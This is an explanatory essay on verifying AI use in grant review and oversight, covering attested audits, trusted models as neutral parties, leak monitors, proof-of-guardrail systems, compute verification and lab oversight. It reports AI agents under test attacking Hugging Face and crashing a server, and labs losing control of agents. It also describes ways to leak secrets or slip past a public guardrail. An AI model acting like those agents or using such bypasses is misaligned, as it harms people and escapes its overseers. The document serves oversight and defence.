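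The optional preparation procedure shrinks a large model to fit the machine that will test it. The foundation checks the TEE's attestation, encrypts its model with a key that only this TEE can use, and uploads it. Software inside the TEE compresses the model, and the TEE signs a statement containing the hashes of the original and the compressed version. Outsiders then know that the compressed model came from the original, without seeing either.

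For the audit, the foundation and the association both check the attestation of a new TEE. The foundation uploads the encrypted model, and the association uploads its encrypted test applications and a program that scores the answers. The program runs in a sandbox, which keeps untrusted code from interfering with the rest of the TEE. As in Imamura's method for testing secret material, the TEE releases only one overall result, such as the average score gap between small and famous universities. The TEE signs this result together with the hashes of the model, the test and the program, and records it in a public log.

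The last procedure runs when the model scores real applications. The TEE first fetches the audit result from the log and stops if the loaded model's hash doesn't match the audited one. With each answer, it signs a statement that links the model, the audit result, the input and the output. The biologist could then check that the association had tested the same model that gave her a 2. If she found evidence of bias that the audit had missed, she could take the signed statement to a regulator.

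The audit covers only the biases that the association's questions test for, so a model can pass 500 tests about universities' names and still be biased in other ways. If the association tests the compressed model and the foundation then uses the full one, the result may not apply to the full model. The signed statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that the two behave alike.

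A bad result might also never reach the log. Schnabl and colleagues don't consider attackers who block messages, so a foundation that could read the result as it was sent might suppress it. The log would need an entry before each audit starts, as it does before each scoring run.

The design also requires the parties to trust the TEE's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This would make the result harder to forge, but every machine would hold the secret weights and the secret questions, and a flaw in any one of them could reveal both.

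### What the prototype cost

The Cambridge prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, in a type of TEE that Amazon offers on its rented servers. This TEE cannot use a GPU, so the model ran on an ordinary processor with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. For comparison, the researchers ran the compressed model without a TEE and the uncompressed model on a GPU. They sent 500 prompts from each of three tests.

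| | TEE, 4 processor cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | No TEE, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Rent per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The paper's summary gives the cost of the protected run as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure doesn't match the measurements. Dividing the unprotected processor's cost of $2.61 by the GPU's $0.12 gives about 21.7, so that figure compares those two. The protected run cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU run.

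Most of this difference comes from the GPU's speed rather than the TEE. The GPU produced text about 100 times as fast as the four-core processor, for less than five times the rent. The TEE reduced speed by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost. Amazon's system reserves part of the server for the host, so the researchers had to rent a server with eight cores to use four.

The unprotected processors scored 52.6% and 48.6%, so the TEE didn't cause the drop in accuracy either. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the drop to the compression and to a smaller limit on the length of text the model could handle. With 500 questions, chance could explain differences of a few points between the three processor runs. The gap between 51.4% and 58.9% is a reason to be careful about how a model is prepared for an audit, because a compressed model's score may not apply to the original.

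The researchers expected a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected one. In later measurements, protection slowed such GPUs by between almost nothing and 40%, which suggests that the protected version could cost much less than they expected.

Even the slow prototype might be good enough for an occasional audit. Writing 500 reports of 260 tokens each would take nearly 20 hours and cost about $7.50, though reading the applications would add to the time and cost. The prototype would be far too slow to score every application in a large grant round.

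### A model as a neutral third party

The two funders have a different problem because the files themselves are secret. Secure multi-party computation, a long-established cryptographic method for such cases, lets several parties calculate a result from their private data while learning nothing except the result. But it needs an exactly specified calculation, and nobody has a formula for deciding whether two grant applications describe the same project.

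Running a language model under this method would avoid that difficulty, but it is extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites a system that takes about five minutes per token with a model of 7 billion weights, so a 260-token report would take almost 22 hours.

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) at Google and Google DeepMind suggest that a model could instead serve as a neutral third party. The funders would agree on a model, its instructions, the inputs it may receive and the answers it may give. Each funder would send its file encrypted. The model would compare the two files, and a separate filter would release only the word "same" or "different".

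The model must also keep no memory of what it reads, because a later user might extract that information. Answering a question doesn't change a language model's weights, but the surrounding system stores text and intermediate values, which it must erase after each case. In Shumailov and colleagues' thought experiment about an ideal system, engineers build an open model into a chip and compare X-rays of the chip with its blueprints. They put the chip in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, cut the power after each use and allow it to answer only with a number from 1 to 10.

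A short list of permitted answers limits the damage from a manipulated model. If *m* is the number of permitted answers and *q* the number of runs, the answers can reveal at most

*L* = *q* · log₂ *m*

bits of information. A single "same" or "different" reveals one bit. Five scores from 1 to 5 have 3,125 possible combinations and so reveal fewer than 12 bits. But 100 yes-or-no questions about one file could reveal up to 100 bits, so the funders also have to limit the number of questions.

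This protection suits narrow questions. Shumailov and colleagues give the examples of two research groups checking whether their projects compete and a regulator checking whether a company stores passwords unsafely. A grant panel could use it to look for duplicate funding or conflicts of interest. It suits scoring applications less well, because applicants expect reasons, and a 200-word explanation could include whole sentences from a confidential file.

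Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the model wrongly answered "same", the biologist might lose both grants, and neither funder could compare the files to find the error. The funders would need a rule that lets an applicant release her own applications if she appeals.

Shumailov and colleagues accept that their guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones, because they depend on how well the model does the task. They tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, could check solutions to a puzzle. Each solution assigned one of three colours to every point in a network, and the model had to determine whether any two linked points shared a colour. On 1,000 random networks, it was right 35% of the time. It approved only 14% of the correct solutions, though 83% of the solutions it approved were correct. They noticed that the model succeeded more often at writing a program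 to do the check.

This result is weak evidence of how current models would compare two grant applications, since the model tested is old and the puzzle requires exact bookkeeping. Still, it gives the funders a reason to test their model on pairs of applications with known answers before they rely on it. They could agree on a conventional program for the exact parts of the question, such as whether two budgets list the same boat.

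Hardware was another obstacle in early 2025. According to Shumailov and colleagues, NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs did not keep their own memory confidential as protected processors do. They also had no way to guarantee that this memory was erased, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on between users.

### What a working version measured

In September 2026, Vasisht Duddu and Xi He of the Vector Institute and the University of Waterloo described what they call the first implementation of the idea. Their system allows free-text answers, so it needs other ways to stop the model from repeating secrets.

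The first step was to train the model to keep a secret while a program altered its activations in whatever way was most likely to make it reveal that secret. The training also penalised large changes in the model's ordinary behaviour.

A second model, the monitor, reads every draft answer. If it finds a secret, a paraphraser rewrites the answer to remove the secret. The TEE signs hashes of the weights, the inputs, the answer, the monitor's verdict and any rewritten text. The system generates a fixed number of tokens for every answer, so nobody can infer from a slow reply that the answer contained a long list.

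Duddu and He tested three applications, each with three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion weights. In the first, several parties asked questions about another party's private document. In the second, each party supplied a private set of texts, and the model named the categories common to all the sets. In the third, parties queried a private database. The quality score measures overlap with the correct answer and runs from 0 to 1. Each leak rate is the share of hostile requests that made the system reveal a secret verbatim.

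| Application | Quality, unprotected | Quality, protected | Leaks, unprotected | Leaks, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 57–100% | 1% |
| Categories in common | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 2–4% |
| Questions to a database | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 79–100% | 0–3% |

The unprotected models also ran inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE hides a file from the machine's operator, but it doesn't stop the model's output from revealing the contents of one user's file to another user. Two funders who ran a shared chatbot in a TEE without other protections would have little privacy from each other.

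The protection usually reduced quality only slightly, but the score of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.778 to 0.638 on finding common categories. This drop is important because, of the three tasks, this one is closest to comparing two funders' files. The models also lost between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points on general tests unrelated to the secrets.

The monitor was essential because training alone sometimes made leaks worse. When users asked Gemma to describe or spell out a secret from the database, the unprotected model revealed it word for word in 61% of cases, and the trained model did so in 89%. The monitor and paraphraser reduced the rate to 5%.

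They were also slow. The models took 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question about a document. To keep the secrets, the monitor added 8.6 seconds, and rewriting an answer added another 29.4. Hashing and signing with the hardware key, which proved what the system did, added only 0.07–0.13% to the time.

Searching a database creates another risk, because an operator who sees which records the software opens may guess what the question was about. The system therefore reads every record for every search. This cut how often an observer could identify the relevant record from 63% to 5%, but search time grows in proportion to the size of the database. Duddu and He consider the method impractical for more than about 100,000 records.

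The measured leak rates are probably too low. An automatic tool marked the secrets in each text by looking for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. If it missed a secret, neither the training nor the monitor protected it, and its disclosure didn't count as a leak. Duddu and He therefore call their figures a lower bound. The most sensitive part of the biologist's file might be an unpublished planting method, which such a tool wouldn't mark.

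They also counted indirect leaks, such as paraphrases, and found protected rates of 0–5%. But Qwen3-8B served as both the monitor and the judge of indirect leaks, so hints too subtle for the monitor to catch may also have gone uncounted. The word-for-word figures don't have this problem, because a program counted exact matches.

A review body would have to treat rewritten answers with care, because if the paraphraser removed part of the model's stated reason for a score of 2, the biologist would receive an explanation that the scoring model had not written. The TEE signs the original answer and the rewrite separately, so an appeal board could see that the answer had been changed. Anyone permitted to read both texts could check whether the rewrite kept the original meaning.

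### Attesting the checker instead of the model

A foundation that uses a closed model usually can't attest the model, but it could still prove that a public checking program examined each report before release. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for AI agents (models that use tools and take actions). Their checkers are guardrails, programs that block unsafe or false output.

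The TEE first loads and measures a public program that contains the guardrail. The developer then loads the private agent as secret data, which the measurement doesn't cover. All messages to and from the agent go through the public program. With each reply, the TEE signs the program's measurement and the value

*d* = H(*x*, *r*)

where *x* is the user's request, *r* the reply and H the hash function. The user compares the measurement with that of the published program and computes *d* again from the request and the reply.

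Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.1. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the user's check detected every change. Replies and guardrail checks took 25–38% longer than without a TEE, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The rented server cost 18.5 times as much because the whole system had to fit in the TEE's memory, but still only 19 cents an hour.

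The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not that the reply is safe. One of the guardrails in the experiment, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. A dishonest developer can also download the public guardrail and test harmful replies against it until one gets through. And if the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only written instructions, which cannot run as programs.

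Another gap is that GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on outside companies' servers in the experiment, so the attestation covered the program that sent text to Llama Guard but not Llama Guard's weights. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust those companies. A checker small enough to run inside the TEE would close this gap.

A useful checker for the seagrass foundation would look for the model's claims that something is missing and search the biologist's file for it. She would then have proof that her file was searched for the sample-size calculation, even though she knew nothing about the closed model. But the checker would find nothing wrong if the model gave her a 2 because of her university and gave her survival estimates as the reason.

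### When neither side trusts the other's chips

Each of these systems relies on a chipmaker or a cloud company. Governments negotiating a treaty on AI might accept neither. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by MIRI, proposes a system for rival states that avoids relying on any shared chip:

1. Glass splitters copy the data on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. Simple devices called network taps hash the copied data.
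2. Only the hashes go to the inspecting state. The operator keeps the data and a list of the jobs the hashes belong to.
3. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching data to a guarded room in its own data centre, with no connection to other networks.
4. At least three sets of computers in the room rerun the chosen jobs. The operator trusts one set, the inspectors another and a third party the last.
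5. A verdict leaves the room only if all the computers agree, and both states see the same message.

Each state needs to trust only its own computers. A rigged computer can cause a disagreement, but it can't make the others accept a false verdict. It can also leak information one bit at a time through deliberate disagreements, so the states would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

The computer that checks the result passes the input to a faster machine but withholds the output that the operator claimed. Even if the operator had tampered with the faster machine, that machine couldn't simply copy the claimed output. Both states need to inspect only simple parts, such as the splitters and the enclosures.

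Cankaya doesn't rely on trusted execution environments because it is very hard to prove that a chip is free of sabotage. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering only its chemical impurities, a change that is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

Nobody has built the whole system. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of it, stresses at Cankaya's request that the system is a proposal and that many pieces still need extensive work. He thinks governments and companies would accept a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but this is a target. His cost estimate for the taps depends on how much unrelated traffic the cables carry, which he lists as an open question. Guards, inspections and a sealed room at every site would add to the cost.

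*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verification in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need purpose-built hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified. In a comment under the online version, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, a reader argues that a first system doesn't have to verify each job conclusively, as long as it gives enough of a signal to raise a warning.

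The taps cannot record computing on machines outside the scheme, and a cheaper or more accurate system would not solve that problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes the design of the taps, puts the prevention of undeclared computing "fully outside of the scope" of the work. A state could follow every rule at its monitored sites and still train a forbidden model in an unregistered warehouse. In the foundation's case, a tap could record an official's discarded runs on the monitored server, but not runs on a laptop.

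A full system of taps and guards would be far too expensive for a grant panel, but a review body could still compare results from different computers. Suppose two companies in a construction dispute distrust each other and the arbitration service. All three could run the same open-weight model on the same case file, with the same instructions and random seed, and accept the draft award only if all three outputs matched. None of them would have to trust a chip that another had supplied.

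The parties' computers would have to round numbers identically. Cankaya has shown with a model of 4 billion weights that software can reproduce a GPU's rounding, given a record of how the GPU ordered its sums, but he hasn't optimised the software for speed. The three-way comparison also works only if all the parties are allowed to see the model and the file. Two funders with confidential applications would still need a guarded room or a TEE.

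### Does attestation require open weights?

The proposals from Google and Cambridge seem to contradict each other on whether the model must be open. Shumailov and colleagues write that running their system in a TEE in effect restricts the parties to open models and open-source software, because full attestation is otherwise impractical or even impossible. Schnabl and colleagues keep the weights secret, identify them by their hash, and need only the surrounding software to be public.

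Much of the disagreement is about what an attestation should establish. A hash of the secret weights file lets the association confirm that the model it tested in March is the one scoring applications in May, but it would need open weights to examine that model without asking the foundation.

| Design | What can stay secret | What the verifier learns | What the verifier has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
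| Schnabl and colleagues | The weights and the test | The model in use is the one that got the published test result | That the test covered the faults that matter |
| Shumailov and colleagues | The parties' files | The agreed model gave one of the agreed answers | That the model is competent |
| Duddu and He | The parties' files | A known model wrote the answer and a known monitor checked it | That the monitor recognises the secrets |
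| Jin and colleagues | The whole agent | A public checker handled this reply | Everything about the agent that the checker doesn't test |
| Cankaya | The weights and customers' data | The declared model produced the sampled output | That no undeclared machines exist |

All but one of these designs also rely on the maker of the hardware, while Cankaya's relies on inspections and guards instead.

Attestation therefore doesn't require open weights if a party only needs to know that a model hasn't changed since an independent test. But the association also needs to run new tests without the foundation's permission. If a surprising ruling in May gave it an idea for a test, it could run the test on an open model the same day. With secret weights, it would have to ask the foundation for another audit, and the foundation might refuse.

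Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model inside the TEE could read the private parts of a system and, without disclosing them, report whether they raise any of the user's stated concerns. They call this a soft guarantee because the public model can make mistakes. The method seems better suited to private software or instructions, which a language model can read, than to billions of weights. The foundation could have a public model check its sealed scoring criteria for a line favouring large universities.

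Openness makes manipulation easier, as Shumailov and colleagues also acknowledge, because anyone who has the weights can prepare a manipulative input offline. An applicant could score thousands of versions of her proposal at home and submit the best one, and nobody would see the attempts. If the model were secret, she could learn from it only by submitting real applications, perhaps once a year. A public guardrail has the same weakness, because its developer can practise getting past it. Duddu and He's experiment illustrates the danger. They assumed attackers who knew the defence and used the model's replies to improve their requests, and such requests almost always succeeded against two of the three unprotected models.

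Yang and colleagues found that edits that raise a paper's score with one model often raise it with another, so keeping the model secret protects less than this comparison suggests. Open weights with sealed criteria therefore still look like the better choice for a funder that expects appeals.

If the foundation has a strong reason to keep the weights secret, an audit that ties them to a hash is much better than the foundation's assurance that the model is fair. The association should choose the questions, write new ones for each round, and have the right to repeat the audit when an applicant brings it a suspicious result.

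## What happens to the human part of the deliberation?

Suppose the association's audit clears the foundation's model, and a signed record proves that the model gave the marine biologist's project a 2. Five panel members still have to decide whether to fund it. The record would be the same whether they debated the score for an hour, copied it into the minutes or never opened the report. The Quebec court that annulled an award for delegation to AI had evidence in the form of invented citations, but a panel that copies a plausible score leaves no such evidence.

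### How people use a model's recommendation

One hiring experiment is close to a grant panel's work. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

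If the biologist's panel behaved the same way, a model that marked down little-known universities would pass its bias on to the members, and the minutes would record a human decision. But the participants were not filling real jobs, and experts in a field might resist the bias more.

Experience seems to protect reviewers from wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

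People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others.

People also neglect good advice. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 for difficult diagnoses. Those doctors scored 76%, and the doctors without access scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. The doctors using GPT-4 wrote their own prompts, so they may have asked poor questions as well as disregarded good answers.

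In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Few of these experiments resemble a panel of five specialists, but they make it hard to assume that a human vote will correct a model's mistakes, so the foundation would have to measure whether it does.

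Investigators with too much to read have the same problem. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside investigators had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. Readers can discount the findings accordingly because the investigators disclosed these weaknesses, but review panels usually give applicants no such warning.

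### Scores before and after the model's report

The foundation can collect evidence of the model's influence by making members commit to a view before they see its report. The review software would withhold the report until a member had signed a score and the public log held its hash, with a random string added. After reading the report, the member would sign a second score and a reason. Researchers who study advice-taking calculate its influence from such pairs:

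*w* = (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / (*a* − *s*₁)

Here *s*₁ is the member's first score, *s*₂ the second and *a* the model's score. A member who doesn't move has a *w* of 0, and one who adopts the model's score has a *w* of 1. In this invented example, the panel considers the biologist's feasibility after the model has given her a 2:

| Member | First score | Second score | *w* | Stated reason for the second score |
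|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | The calculation is in the appendix, page 14 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | Sample size unclear |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1 | Agree with the report |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | Searched the converted text and found no calculation |
| E | 2 | 2 | undefined | Budget for boats is too low |

The average fell from 3.4 to 2.6. Members C and D have the same *w*, but only D tried to check the report, and the text D used was missing the appendix because the software had dropped it. An appeal board could open the PDF at page 14 and see within a minute that A was right. E's low score came before the model's report, so the model didn't cause it.

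A member could enter a throwaway first score to unlock the report, though someone who gave every application a 3 would stand out in the log.

Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's has both benefits and drawbacks. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including asking for their own answer first. In their experiment with 199 people, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first therefore suits a panel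 with a weak model better than one with a strong model.

The foundation should ask members for a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the model's score, and any reason that concerns a fact should cite a page of the application. Many organisations would ask for a reason only when a member disagrees, which makes agreeing easier for someone with sixty files to finish.

The software can also log how long each member had a file open. A member who finished sixty files in a four-hour afternoon spent an average of four minutes on each, too little to read thousands of words. A long time in the log is much weaker evidence that a member read the file, because it can stay open while the member is away.

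For stronger evidence, the foundation could include a few old applications, plant errors in the model's reports on them, and count how many errors the members catch. A missed error would not harm any current applicant, and the results would show whether the panel was checking the model at all. Members should know in advance that such tests occur, but not which files are tests.

### What recording did at the Federal Reserve

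Members may deliberate differently if they know that somebody could later read their reasons. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied this in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff had long taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members generally believed that the staff then recorded over the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that transcripts existed. The Federal Reserve then agreed to publish them with a delay of about five years.

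In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), the three economists used software that groups words into topics to measure what each member talked about before and after the disclosure. The economy and the agenda had also changed over those years, so a simple comparison would not have isolated the effect of the transcripts. The economists therefore compared newer members with veterans:

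*D* = (*N*₂ − *N*₁) − (*V*₂ − *V*₁)

*N* and *V* stand for the behaviour of newer and veteran members before (1) and after (2) the disclosure, such as the number of topics they raised. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. Changes that affect both groups equally cancel out.

The study found both a benefit and a harm. When members took turns describing the economy, the newer ones covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests better preparation. In the debate over how to set interest rates, they participated less and stayed closer to Greenspan's topics. To weigh the two effects, the economists measured how much each member's topics reappeared in colleagues' later remarks. By this measure, newer members became more influential, so the economists concluded that the gain in preparation probably outweighed the conformity.

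However, influence on a conversation only indirectly measures the quality of a decision. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that Federal Reserve rate-setters voiced less disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after 1993. Rate-setters also have public careers and a famous chairman, while grant panellists are often anonymous, so the balance for grant panels could differ in either direction.

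The benefit appeared in prepared statements and the harm in open debate, so the foundation could record members' first scores, final scores and reasons, but not their discussion. An appeal board would lose some evidence of how members persuaded each other, but a member could still say "I think I was wrong about this" without creating evidence for an appeal.

### Confidential, public or sealed

Conformity is not the only argument for confidentiality. A panellist who criticises a famous applicant may need that applicant's support in a later round, and the files contain unpublished ideas. AI companies also have security reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind the company's safety decisions is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators access and has them publish their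 evidence and conclusions.

Keeping deliberations secret protects a careless panel as well as a candid one, and an applicant can't appeal against reasons she has never seen. Publishing every member's scores would solve that, but it would put more pressure on new members.

As a compromise, the panel could keep a sealed record. It would encrypt the scores and reasons for each case and publish a hash of each file. Two outside custodians would each hold part of the key, so that neither could open a file alone. If the biologist appealed, the custodians would open only her file, for the appeal board. They could also compute the panel's average *w* for the whole round and publish it without identifying anyone.

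Members would still know that somebody might read what they wrote. At the Federal Reserve, delaying publication by about five years didn't prevent conformity. A sealed record should have a weaker effect, since few applicants appeal. The Federal Reserve study can't show how much weaker, because publication was certain. The foundation also has to decide when the custodians should destroy the key. Destroying it early reassures members but leaves less time for an appeal if researchers find a flaw in the hardware.

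### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The bodies that oversee AI developers publish much less about their deliberations than central banks do. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had four members in late 2025 and can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

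Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested delays twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. He said the committee's requests for more information had delayed other releases and that the company had not pushed back. Outsiders still don't know which models the committee delayed or why, and OpenAI hasn't published the document that defines the committee's authority.

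They also don't know what the committee had heard before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a security evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has dedicated staff to help it follow such events.

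An attested record could show which model produced the test results the committee received and that nobody edited them afterwards. If the committee also logged a hash of its sealed minutes before each release, outsiders could check that a document existed by then. They would have to take its contents on trust until a court or regulator opened it.

A record of what reached the committee would omit incidents that staff never reported to it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its testing practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but disclosed only 27 publicly. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's response that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" and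 that every major lab faces the problem. As with discarded scoring runs, the remedy would be to enter each test in an independent log before it starts.

### The embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models on the developer's terms. When the non-profit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. In September, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too.

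Anthropic began giving METR employee-level access in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions in limited areas such as customer data. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

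OpenAI's arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that standards for embedded assessments don't exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

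Some of the terms leave evidence of what the assessors couldn't see. Transluce will publish which access it requested and what OpenAI declined. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes a similar rule for Apollo. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm.

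Outsiders can compare these published terms now and the reports later. With attested runs, they could also check that the model an assessor tested was the one OpenAI had declared. If Transluce published a hash of its full report when delivering the report to the committee, a court could later establish whether the committee's copy was complete and what OpenAI had removed from the public version. Neither measure would make up for conversations an assessor wasn't allowed to have.

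### Auditors under the White House accord and state law

Six companies pledged under the White House accord of September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and evaluators have no uniform rules. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Outsiders can check that a company has named an assessor, but they have no common standard for judging whether the assessment was adequate. If the assessor published a hash of its test plan before starting and the plan itself afterwards, outsiders could at least see whether anyone had dropped a test that went badly.

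Illinois and California law also anticipate auditors, who will need a specific standard to audit against. Not For Private Gain observes that OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53 if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, but that the framework says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from third parties. An auditor could find OpenAI compliant with that line even if it had consulted nobody.

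Auditors also need the documents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has tested that claim yet. Auditors have to know that a document exists before they can ask for it. An independent log of hashes would let them request the file behind each entry and notice if one were missing.

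### The unpublished federal review

The US government's review of new models before release gives outsiders even less to check. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers may voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days. The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, including the thresholds for which models it covers. A source familiar with the briefing said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, objects that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only technology companies know them.

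The reported plan includes detailed logs of who gains access to a submitted model. Those logs could help investigate a leak, but they wouldn't show whether officials applied the same threshold to two competing companies. To make that possible to check, the government could publish a hash of the framework with a random string added, and log each submission and decision with the version then in force. A congressional committee with security clearance could later compare the cases with the rules and know that nobody had rewritten the rules in between.

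The developer could also publish the hash of the weights it submitted. If it then offered attested runs, its customers could check that they were using the model the government had reviewed. They still couldn't tell whether the officials had found anything wrong with it.
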